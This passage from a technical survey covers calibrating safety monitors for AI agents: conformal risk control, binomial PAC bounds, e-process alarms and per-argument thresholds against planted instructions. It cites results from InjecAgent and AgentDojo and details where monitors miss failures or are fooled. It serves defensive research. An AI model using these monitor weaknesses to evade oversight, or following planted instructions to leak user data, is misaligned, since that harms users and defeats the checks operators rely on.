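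The value of λ* depends on which n + 1 runs are in the collection but not on their order. If the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to be any member of the collection. Its expected loss at λ* is then the collection's average loss at λ*, which is at most α by definition. Together these steps give

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)] ≤ α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a miss, so a limit on the expected loss is also a limit on the run-level risk. The argument also requires a threshold that is safe for every run, and a threshold that always triggers action meets this requirement.

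The proof uses only Lᵢ(λ) from each run, and it reorders whole runs, never the steps within them. If the assistant misreads a name at step 3 and repeats the mistake in 20 emails, the 20 related misses count as one bad run, both in calibration and in operation.

Calibrating whole runs also avoids the large minimum sample needed when the limit is divided among steps. Ray proves a certificate of each kind, and only the per-step version divides the limit. With a 5% limit and 40 steps, that version needs at least 799 labelled violations. If one run in ten contains a single violation, the operator would have to label about 8,000 runs to collect them.

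The method also keeps the average risk close to the limit α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average risk is at most 2/(n + 1) below α, or 0.4 percentage points for 500 runs, if the runs are independent, the scores have no ties and violations are common enough for the limit to matter. They tested this on medical images of gut polyps, limiting the average share of polyp pixels missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed was 9.87%.

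#### Losses that are not monotone

The proof requires the loss to be monotone in λ. The share of alarms that are false doesn't meet this requirement, because raising λ removes some true alarms and some false ones, so the share can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which the procedure's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the value of α. Their fix replaces each run's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any higher threshold. This restores the guarantee, but makes the procedure very cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

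Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when the operator chooses from a fixed list of m thresholds, the risk can exceed α by at most an amount on the order of √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds and 500 runs, this is about 0.1, twice the office assistant's 5% budget. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach. It splits the proof into two steps, showing that monotonicity makes the choice of threshold stable and that stability controls the risk. Other stable ways of choosing a threshold can therefore have similar guarantees.

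### Confidence in one particular threshold

The 5% limit applies to the average risk over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. If the runs are independent and no scores are tied, the true risk of a threshold chosen by rank exactly follows a Beta distribution. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses this distribution to turn an average guarantee into a high-confidence one. A threshold at the 25th smallest of 500 scores has an average risk of 4.99%, but its true risk falls outside the range from 3.5% to 6.7% about one time in ten. About 47% of operators who followed the procedure correctly would exceed the 5% limit, though most of them by a small amount.

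The true miss rate varies much more around its average when the sample is small. Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 5% of violating runs and has recorded only 19 of them, the minimum needed to guarantee that rate on average. The threshold is then the lowest of the 19 scores. Its average miss rate is 5%, but there is a 38% chance that its true miss rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

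A PAC bound limits the chance of such a bad draw. At any fixed threshold, the number of misses in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial upper limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the highest miss rate that would still produce so few misses with probability δ. With no misses, it is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ.

If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of 59 runs without a miss would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 clean runs are just enough to establish a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The table gives the smallest sample for several miss-rate limits, assuming no misses at the chosen threshold.

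| Limit | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.125% (5% split over 40 steps) | 799 | 2,396 |

If the limit is on the share of violating runs missed, these numbers count only violating runs. When one run in ten contains a violation, collecting 59 violating runs takes about 590 runs in total. Larger samples can contain some misses and still meet the guarantee. With 500 runs and a 5% limit, the average guarantee allows up to 24 misses and the 95% guarantee allows up to 16.

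#### Searching over thresholds

The binomial limit applies to one threshold fixed in advance, but the operator wants to compare many and keep the most permissive. If the loss is monotone, the operator can do this without weakening the guarantee. Bates and colleagues used this fact in 2021 in a method called risk-controlling prediction sets. The operator computes an upper limit for every threshold and deploys the largest λ whose upper limit is at most α. The operator can deploy a threshold beyond the point where the true risk first rises above α only if the recorded runs show so few misses at that point that its upper limit is at most α. This happens with probability at most δ, because the point depends on the true risk and not on the sample.

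Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and others, doesn't require monotonicity. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and it deploys a threshold only if that hypothesis is rejected. Testing many candidates normally requires a statistical correction. Kotte avoids this by testing in a fixed order, from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

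For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of names extracted incorrectly, the binomial limit doesn't apply and the operator needs a more general bound. Kotte compared three such bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and risk target. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and produced single outputs, such as answers and extracted names, rather than agent runs. At targets of 20% or less, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, a Bernstein bound that uses the measured variance certified 72, and a betting method related to e-processes certified 80. None of the certified combinations in that comparison exceeded its target on the test data.

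The choice of bound matters most when data are scarce. Kotte's version of Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 clean cases to establish a 5% limit at 95% confidence, while the binomial limit requires 59. A monitor's loss for a run is either 0 or 1, so the office assistant's operator should use the binomial limit.

### Certificates that are met by blocking everything

In Ray's test of 23 judges, every judge blocked everything at a 5% miss target because the sample was too small. The data contained 35 violations, which Ray repeatedly split in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The lowest miss rate the rule could certify was 1/18, or 5.6%, with 17 violations and 1/19, or 5.3%, with 18. Both are above the 5% target, so the rule blocked everything regardless of how good the judge was.

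A second test by Ray confirms that better judges don't help when the sample is too small for the target. On a set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge with 32 billion parameters ranked violations above acceptable calls almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but at a 5% target it also blocked everything. At 10%, where the sample was large enough, the smallest judge still blocked every acceptable call, a judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58%, and the two largest blocked 3% and 4%.

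With three more violations in the first dataset, each half would have had 19, enough for the rule to set a real threshold at 5%. That threshold would have been the lowest score among the 19 violations, so a single violation that the judge rated harmless could still have made the monitor block most acceptable actions. The 10% target had the same problem, because the threshold is also the lowest score with 17 or 18 violations. This helps explain why Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of acceptable items there.

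Meeting a target miss rate in a test also does not certify it, because the upper confidence limit may still be above the target. Ray tested each judge at four targets, for 92 combinations in total. The monitor blocked everything in 24 of them. In another 42, the measured miss rate met the target but its upper confidence limit did not. In the remaining 26, the upper limit met the target without the monitor blocking everything.

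Gao sets thresholds only from observed scores and issues none when the sample is too small to support the target, instead of extrapolating into the tail. Gao traces these minimum sample sizes to Neyman–Pearson classification, an older branch of statistics that limits one type of error and minimises the other. An operator who receives no threshold knows that more labels are needed, but might blame the judge if given a threshold that blocks everything.

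### Accepted runs that fail

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to whole runs of agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step receives a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the score of the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

where T is the number of steps. The system accepts the run if S is at most λ and otherwise intervenes, for example by retrieving again or asking a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed. The threshold is the largest one that satisfies the inequality given earlier, and the operator may choose a stricter one to suit other goals without losing the guarantee.

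The score combines evidence from many steps, but it grows with the length of the run. Forty harmless steps that each score 0.05 give a run score of 0.87. A run of three steps with scores of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05 gets only 0.82, although one of its steps looks dangerous. The guarantee still holds, because it holds for any score, but long runs trigger unnecessary interventions. The paper also offers a weighted average, which avoids this problem but can dilute the effect of a single bad step.

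#### Failures that the final answer hides

Opoku and Banahene argue that checking only the final answer is not enough. Let A be 1 if the system accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if V or U is 1, and splitting the failures by V gives

P(accepted and failed) = P(A = 1, V = 1) + P(A = 1, V = 0, U = 1).

Calibration on final answers controls only the first term. If 3% of runs are accepted with a wrong answer and another 6% are accepted with a correct-looking answer based on an unsupported document, the operator measures a 3% failure rate when the real rate is 9%. The office assistant could likewise email private data during a task and then summarize the task accurately.

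The identity gives a strong reason to label whole runs but a weaker reason to score them. If the labels covered every step, conformal risk control would still be valid with a score based on the final answer alone. But the monitor would have to stop more runs, because such a score can't separate correct-looking answers that follow a failure from those that don't.

#### What the 8% target permits

The experiments set a risk limit of 8% and then made retrieval and tool use harder partway through. In a simulation, the risk after the change was 10.4% with calibration on the final answer, 1.3% with a fixed threshold on the whole-run score, and 0.6% with the full method, which also adapts to changing conditions. On retrieval tasks built from SQuAD, a public set of reading questions, the risk was 31.7% with the final-answer method and close to zero with both whole-run methods.

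The hardest test used a working agent loop that retrieved SQuAD passages and sometimes called a counting tool. It involved no language model, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on deployed agents. The fixed whole-run threshold had a risk of 22.9%, well over the limit, because the later tasks were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. The full method reduced the risk to 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of tasks.

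The 5.5% is the share of all runs that both failed and were accepted by the system. The system accepted 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs failed. A user who sees an accepted answer would probably care more about the 40%. The table gives the same calculation for the final-answer method and compares both methods with accepting every run. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the harder tasks, so at least that share of runs on those tasks failed.

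| Monitor | Stopped | Accepted and failed | Accepted and succeeded | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | at least 91.4% | at most 8.6% | at least 91.4% |
| Final answer only | 56.4% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 81% |
| ToolChain-CRC | 86.4% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 40% |

The table also shows that ToolChain-CRC was good at telling failed runs from successful ones. Both monitors let through the same share of successful runs, so ToolChain-CRC's extra interventions fell almost entirely on runs that failed. The method's weakness is in what its target measures, since a monitor that stopped 92% of runs at random would meet an 8% limit even if every run failed.

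In another of the paper's tests, the system would have met the 8% risk limit even if every run it accepted had failed. It intervened in 97.7% of the later tasks, accepting only 2.3% of runs, and the reported risk was 0.3%. These rounded figures imply that roughly 13% of the accepted runs failed. Several of the paper's other intervention rates combine the periods before and after the change, so they don't allow the same calculation.

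#### Limiting failures among accepted runs

An operator can instead limit the failure rate among accepted runs, but this takes different mathematics. Calculating that rate means dividing by the share of runs accepted, which depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the good runs than of the bad ones, so the failure rate among the rest does not always fall as the threshold tightens. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that ordinary conformal risk control avoids this problem because it never divides by the share of accepted cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) handles the problem with two thresholds, one for deciding which cases to accept and another for controlling the error among them.

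Exact binomial limits are simpler to use when runs are independent. At a fixed threshold, each calibration run is either rejected, accepted and successful, or accepted and failed. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) shows that, given the number of accepted runs, the number of failures among them follows a binomial distribution. The operator can therefore apply the Clopper–Pearson limit to the accepted runs alone, and the sample sizes in the earlier table then count only these runs. If a monitor accepts 13.6% of runs, an operator needs about 434 runs to obtain 59 accepted ones, all of which must succeed.

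Some targets are out of reach however much data the operator collects. Let μ be the share of runs that fail without a monitor and p the share that the monitor accepts. If at most a fraction α of accepted runs fail, then accepted failures make up at most αp of all runs. The rejected runs can account for at most 1 − p more, so μ ≤ αp + 1 − p. Rearranging gives Kotte's lower limit on interventions:

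share of runs stopped ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For losses that never reach 1, Kotte replaces the 1 in the denominator with the largest possible loss, which gives a higher minimum. The limit is attainable only with a score that identifies failures perfectly. With a less accurate score, the monitor has to stop more runs.

If 10% of the office assistant's runs contain violations and the operator wants at most 5% among the runs allowed to finish, the monitor must stop at least 5.3% of runs. On the agent test above, meeting a target of 8% failures among accepted runs would have required stopping at least 91% of all runs. ToolChain-CRC stopped 86.4%, and even a perfect score could not have met the target at that rate. The only remedies would have been to stop more runs or improve the agent.

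Kotte's measurements agree with the formula. In the 159 combinations of model, dataset and target where the base error rate exceeded the target, every certified method stopped at least the minimum number of cases. Extracting data into a fixed format had an average loss of 3% and was easy to certify. One set of factual questions had an error rate of 80%, and no method certified it even at a 20% target. An operator can make this check with a small labelled sample before collecting a full calibration set.

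### Guarantees for single actions

Labeling whole runs is expensive, so some researchers calibrate on single actions instead. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a monitor calibrated this way for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, given the current screen and the user's original goal. To resist planted commands, the monitor treats all text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model decides whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider, or abort.

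Feng and colleagues use conformal risk control to set the threshold, with a loss of 1 if an action is harmful and the monitor executes it. A 1% setting limits harmful executed actions to 1% of all proposed actions, although they describe it as allowing at most 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful. If the monitor executes half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful. By the union bound, a 1% limit per action allows harm in up to 40% of runs with 40 actions.

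Dependence between actions is another problem. One of the paper's tests used 1,075 labelled actions, which would come from only about 27 runs if each run had 40 actions. Feng and colleagues keep segments of a run together when they split the data. This prevents nearly identical actions from appearing on both sides of the split, but it doesn't make the actions within a segment exchangeable.

The evaluation of CORA used Phone-Harm, a set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks that people wrote for the study. On the harmful tasks, CORA handled 79.8% correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, the agent it was built around. But its harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above the unguarded agent's 3.6%. It intervened unnecessarily in 19.2% of cases on the harmful set and 0.4% on the harmless one. These results suggest that CORA often chooses a suitable response, but they provide no evidence that it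 reduces harmful actions. They also can't confirm the guarantee, because the test tasks came from a different source than the calibration data.

#### Separate limits for recipients, credentials and content

A limit on whole actions can hide failures in the most important part of an action. Untrusted text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient or the password. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each type of argument in a tool call, such as recipients and accounts, credentials, commands, and content. The loss is 1 if the monitor allows an argument that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes.

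If recipients and accounts make up 12% of all arguments, a 1% limit on the average violation rate across all arguments permits violations in as many as 8% of recipients and accounts, since 0.12 × 8% is about 1%. The paper gives an extreme example from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted malicious instructions. With a 10% limit on the average rate, only 2.9% of all arguments were violations, but the monitor allowed every attacked recipient or account.

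Setting a separate limit for each type requires enough data for each one. Recipients and accounts supplied 145 to 531 calibration examples per model, enough for a 1% average guarantee, but credentials supplied at most 22. Combining data from six models gave about 91 credentials, enough to support a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. A 1% limit would need roughly 300. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with recipients and commands, but the resulting certificate covers only the group as a whole, so credentials alone could exceed 1% without violating it.

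The method was tested by replaying recorded runs from six models. The table compares it with a single average limit and with a simple fixed threshold modelled on an earlier defence called PACT. An attack counts as successful if it changes any high-risk argument in the run.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
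| Fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| One average limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Separate limits | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

Separate limits stopped every attack but also prevented most useful work. When the monitor restored a trusted value instead of rejecting the call, task completion rose to 25.2%, still below the 32.3% for the fixed threshold. Much of the lost task completion comes from a weak detector, which has an AUROC of only 0.71. It compares each argument with the untrusted text and the user's request. Replaying recorded runs can't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish the task after a block.

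Most of the benefit came from setting a separate threshold for each type of argument, not from the conformal correction. When the researchers applied thresholds from one setting to eight new combinations of model and attack, ordinary thresholds set separately for each type met a 2% limit every time, as did the conformal ones. The correction helped when they recalibrated on a small sample from the new setting, raising the share of conditions within the limit from 89.4% to 97.5%.

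The high-confidence version of this certificate also requires the arguments to be independent. An email to five recipients supplies five related examples, which can make the sample seem larger than it is. Rahman and colleagues suggest keeping one randomly chosen argument of each type per run, or recording whether any argument of that type failed in the run. The second option applies whole-run calibration to one type of argument at a time. The certificate still doesn't cover the choice of tool, the order of calls, or actions the agent should have taken but didn't.

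## Raising an alarm while a run is still going

Whole-run calibration limits the share of runs with an error, but the monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm during the run, using only the steps so far. If the office assistant emails a customer list to an outsider at step 12, an alarm at step 40 comes too late to prevent the leak. The operator therefore wants a check after every step, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm that interrupts acceptable work.

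### How repeated checks add up

False alarms add up over many steps, as misses do. Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the steps in acceptable runs and the errors are independent, it interrupts 64% of acceptable 20-step runs. The figure can be lower or higher if the errors are dependent.

An ordinary significance test has its stated error rate only if the operator decides in advance when to run it. If the operator repeats the test after every step of a 40-step run and stops at the first significant result, random fluctuations have up to 40 chances to cause a false alarm, even if each test uses all the scores so far. Dividing the 5% error rate among the steps keeps the chance of a false alarm during the whole run within that limit. But if the monitor tests each step alone, a step then has to look extremely unusual to trigger an alarm, and a series of mildly suspicious steps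 never will.

### Evidence that stays valid at every step

A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running total of evidence and limiting the chance that the total ever gets large by accident. The total is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at each step against the hypothesis that the run is successful. If the run is successful, every bet is fair, so the gambler is unlikely to become rich.

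Let Mₜ be the gambler's money, or the evidence, after step t. The sequence is a martingale if the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. An e-process is a non-negative sequence that never exceeds some test martingale, so any upper bound on the martingale also applies to the e-process.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, supplies that limit. If the run is successful,

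P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting the first time the evidence Mₜ reaches 1/α, and otherwise continues to the end of the run. All the bets are fair, so the expected final amount is still 1. Let q be the share of successful runs in which the evidence reaches 1/α. Those runs contribute at least q/α to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So q/α is at most 1, and q is at most α. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, and at most a share α of successful runs will ever trigger it. The operator doesn't need to know how long the run will be.

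#### An example with two scores

Suppose a judge rates how well a run is going at each step as either high or low. The scores are independent, and a low score has probability 0.6 in a failing run and 0.2 in a successful one. A low score therefore multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In a successful run the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence is a martingale.

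With α at 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. The evidence starts at 1, and three low scores in a row bring it to 3, 9 and then 27, so the monitor raises an alarm at step 3. If the second score is high and the rest are low, the evidence goes to 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and then 40.5, and the monitor raises the alarm at step 5.

In runs of 40 steps, this rule interrupts about 3.5% of successful runs. The figure is below 5% because the evidence usually overshoots 20 instead of hitting it exactly. The rule catches 72% of failing runs within 10 steps and 93% within 20. A monitor that raised an alarm at every low score would interrupt 89% of successful runs within 10 steps. A monitor that split the 5% among single steps could never raise an alarm, because even a low score has a 20% chance at each step of a successful run.

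Multiplying the factors in this way is valid only if the scores are independent. If the judge instead scored the first step and then repeated that score, the rule would count a low first score three times and raise an alarm at step 3. A successful run has a 20% chance of a low first score, so the false-alarm rate would be 20%, four times the limit.

The remedy is to compare the probability of the whole sequence of scores under each hypothesis:

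Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where p₀ is the distribution of scores in failing runs and p₁ the distribution in successful ones. For the judge that repeats itself, this ratio stays at 3 after a low first score, however many copies follow. The ratio is a martingale in successful runs whatever the dependence between steps. In failing runs, its logarithm grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process, which is why it tends to reach the threshold early.

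### Learning the evidence from labelled runs

Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for a real agent. The method of Sadhuka and colleagues, called e-valuator and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates their ratio from labelled runs. For each step t, a simple classifier takes in the scores so far and estimates the probability gₜ that the run will succeed. If π is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

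Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 90% of runs succeed, and after three low scores the classifier estimates a 60% chance of success. The evidence is (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 6. The run is still more likely to succeed than fail, but its scores are six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The evidence reaches 20 when the estimated chance of success falls to about 31%.

An estimated ratio is not exactly a martingale, and small errors can build up over a long run. For example, if the evidence grew by an average of 5% per step in successful runs instead of staying level, then over 40 steps the limit that Ville's inequality places on the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 35%.

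Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend replacing 1/α with a threshold set from data. They train the classifiers on half the labelled runs. For each successful run in the other half, they record the highest evidence it reached, then choose a threshold from these values using the binomial calculation from the previous section. The resulting PAC bound holds even if the classifiers are poor, though the monitor then catches fewer failures. This guarantee comes from the labelled runs, and e-process theory only provides a good quantity to put a threshold on.

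To keep false alarms below 5% on average, the researchers set a target of 4.5% and allow a 0.5% chance that the calibration data are unrepresentative. This requires at least 116 successful runs in the half of the data used to set the threshold. If 90% of runs succeed, the operator needs about 260 labelled runs in total.

#### What the tests found

The tests covered six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. The agents were two tool-using systems and the model Claude Sonnet 4. A run counted as a failure if its final answer was wrong, so the results concern mistakes and not safety violations. The judges were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and repeated each test on 50 random splits.

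With the data-based threshold, e-valuator kept the false alarm rate below the limit on all six datasets. The table compares it with three alternatives on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, with the false alarm limit set at 40%.

| Alarm rule | Successful runs interrupted | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw probability of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
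| Learned evidence, randomised 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, PAC threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Learned evidence, PAC threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The randomised rule uses the 1/α threshold until the last step, where it lowers the threshold by a random factor. The rule would be valid if the ratio were exact. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the set limits on a set of medical questions but exceeded them on HotpotQA and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers attribute the excess to errors in the estimated ratio.

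The advantage over the raw score is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The PAC threshold on the raw score produced less than a third of the permitted false alarms. One likely reason is that the judge wrote its probability as text, and such answers tend to cluster on a few round numbers. Many runs then share the same lowest score, and no threshold can separate them. A judge with finer scores might have caught many more failures with the same rule. A limit of 40% is also much looser than most operators would accept.

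Stopping failing runs early saved a modest amount of computation. On MATH, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, the word fragments that models generate, while accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Randomly skipping 16% of the problems would have saved as many tokens on average and left accuracy at about 48%. The other rules used more than 98% of the tokens for accuracy similar to e-valuator's. The best result, on one dataset, kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

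On MATH, the method needed only a few hundred labelled runs to give stable results. With 100, false alarms stayed within the limit on average, but both error rates varied more from split to split. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's first action largely decides whether it succeeds, but the judge may also have been reacting to how hard the problem was.

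### Bounding misses instead

These guarantees limit false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the two hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes "this run will fail", and the operator sets the threshold from runs labelled as failing, which for the office assistant are runs that contain a violation. In the example with two scores, a high score now doubles the evidence that the run is safe, and a low score divides it by three. Five high scores in a row give 32, which passes the threshold of 20. At most 5% of failing runs will ever pass that threshold.

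But the swapped test clears runs instead of raising alarms. For the bound to cover misses, the monitor must treat every run it hasn't cleared as suspect, for example by holding back the run's emails and payments or passing them to a person. In the example, even a perfect run of four steps reaches only 16, so the monitor can never clear it. Real runs may take longer to clear, because an agent can behave well for 30 steps and then leak data. If the labelled failing runs include such cases, early high scores are only weak evidence of safety.

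*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* argues that sequential tests such as e-valuator can limit only false alarms. This is true of e-valuator's alarm as tested, but not of the swapped version. The paper's own method for limiting misses is easier to use, because it keeps the same alarm and changes only which runs set the threshold.

### One threshold on the latest score

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a judge estimates the probability that the output is safe or correct at every step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold, and it keeps no running total across steps. The researchers set the threshold with either conformal risk control or an upper confidence limit, which gives a PAC bound. Both methods treat a whole run as one case, so repeated checks don't weaken their guarantees.

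The researchers compared this rule with two versions of e-valuator, one using the 1/α threshold and the other the PAC threshold. All the monitors used the same scores and calibration data. One task was to detect wrong solutions to MATH problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, wrote the solutions, and a model trained to check mathematical reasoning judged them. The other task was to detect harmful output in FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, and in Anthropic's Red Teaming data, which contains longer conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

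Every monitor stayed within its false-alarm limits except e-valuator with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. Together with the results on HotpotQA and MATH, this gives operators good reason not to rely on 1/α when they have estimated the evidence from data.

The paper shows most of its detection rates only in graphs. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives approximate figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%. In each pair in the table, the first figure is for the single threshold set with conformal risk control and the second is for e-valuator. In the last column, a missed failure counts as one caught at the end of the run.

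| Task | Failures caught | Share of the run before the alarm, caught failures only | Same, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% / 80% | 35% / 40% | 48% / 52% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% / 76% | 40% / 49% | 55% / 61% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% / 99.5% | 14% / 14% | 14% / 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% / 54% | 26% / 55% | 76% / 76% |

The researchers emphasise that the single threshold raises alarms earlier. It does so by a few percentage points on the mathematics problems. On the Red Teaming data, it appears to do so only because the comparison leaves out the failures each monitor missed. The single threshold caught fewer conversations, probably the more obvious ones, and its advantage disappears when misses are included. The comparison also slightly favours the single threshold because conformal risk control permits a looser threshold than a PAC bound.

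These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many failures as e-valuator on HotpotQA. The quality of the judge may explain much of the difference. On FineHarm, the researchers used a judge trained to spot harm word by word, and its latest score already held almost all the useful information. On the Red Teaming data, they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier not trained for this task, and the earlier scores added a lot of information to the latest one. The HotpotQA judge was also weak.

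The simpler rule is therefore a sensible default when the judge is strong and is given the whole run so far. It needs no extra classifiers, so every labelled run can help set the threshold. E-valuator is more promising when single scores are noisy, or when the normal score changes during a run. Suppose the office assistant's judge always gives low scores during the first few steps. A fixed threshold has to be low enough to avoid false alarms at those steps, so it would miss the same score at step 30, when it would be a real warning.

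The quality of the judge matters more than the choice between these rules. The researchers replaced the trained judge with the lowest probability that Mistral-7B assigned to any token in a step. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this reduced detection from over 90% to about 50% for all four monitors.

The researchers also set the threshold using failing runs, to bound misses instead. On MATH, this kept the miss rate within the chosen limits but produced more false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5.

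### An alarm that needs the true labels

ToolChain-CRC, the method of Opoku and Banahene for calibrating whole runs, also includes an alarm that can stop a run partway. It builds its evidence from losses instead of judge scores. If Rₛ is the loss at step s and α the acceptable risk, the evidence after t steps is the product of the factors

exp(η(Rₛ − α) − ψ),

where η sets how strongly the evidence reacts. The correction ψ keeps the average factor at or below 1 as long as the risk is acceptable. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at 1/δ then has a false-alarm probability of at most δ.

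Suppose α is 8%, η is 2, and the loss is 1 for a failed step and 0 otherwise. With the smallest valid correction, a failed step multiplies the evidence by 4.9 and any other step multiplies it by 0.66. Two failures in a row give 24, enough for an alarm at a 5% false-alarm limit.

The mathematics is correct, but computing the alarm requires knowing which steps failed. Opoku and Banahene explain that the raw scores are available while the agent works and that the audited labels come later. For most failures, the operator can't compute the evidence in time. If the office assistant's operator did learn during a run that an email had leaked private data, the operator should stop the run at once rather than wait for statistical evidence. Within a run, the alarm makes sense only for failures that a program can detect immediately and that are tolerable in small numbers, such as searches that return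 nothing useful. It could also track audited results over many runs, which a later section covers.

Replacing the losses with judge scores would void the guarantee. With the settings above, if a judge gave every harmless step a risk score of 0.3, each score would multiply the evidence by 1.2 and the alarm would go off by step 17 of every run. To use judge scores, the operator would first have to learn how they are distributed in acceptable runs, as e-valuator does.

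The operator also has to set an acceptable risk for each step, whereas the 8% limit in the rest of the paper applies to a whole run. If the operator reuses 8% as the per-step limit, an agent at that limit will fail in about 96% of 40-step runs, yet the alarm will stay silent in at least 95% of runs. The operator would have to choose a much lower one. The paper reports no experiments on how often this alarm goes off wrongly, so its practical value is unknown.

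### From good ranking to a usable alarm

All these alarms depend on how well the judge separates failing runs from the most suspicious-looking acceptable ones. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, and most acceptable cases are easy to tell from failures. Gao examined three settings besides the AgentDojo test described earlier, in which a judge with an AUROC of 0.92 caught nothing. The table covers judges that combine a model's internal activations with information from the visible text. For each false-alarm budget, it gives the share of positive cases detected and, in brackets, the actual false-alarm rate on the test data.

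| What the judge detects | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.96 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Requests that a model will refuse | 0.93 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Planted instructions an agent will follow (AgentDojo) | 0.80 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
| Browser tasks that an agent will fail | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

The causes differ between the rows. For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent acceptable cases for calibration. Even at the 10% budget, setting a threshold with 95% confidence requires 29.

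The high-stakes requests included 69 acceptable calibration cases, just enough to set a threshold at a 5% budget, and that threshold had to be the highest score among them. The monitor used only 0.7% of its 5% budget, so some of the missed cases are due to the small sample rather than the judge. More data would help less with predicting refusals, where Gao had 372 acceptable cases. There, a monitor using only activations detected just 75% of refusals at the 5% budget, even with a looser threshold that left out the safety margin.

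On AgentDojo, the calibration data didn't match the test data because the two used different user tasks. The code, model and threshold were unchanged. At the 10% budget, the monitor that used only activations raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (19%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

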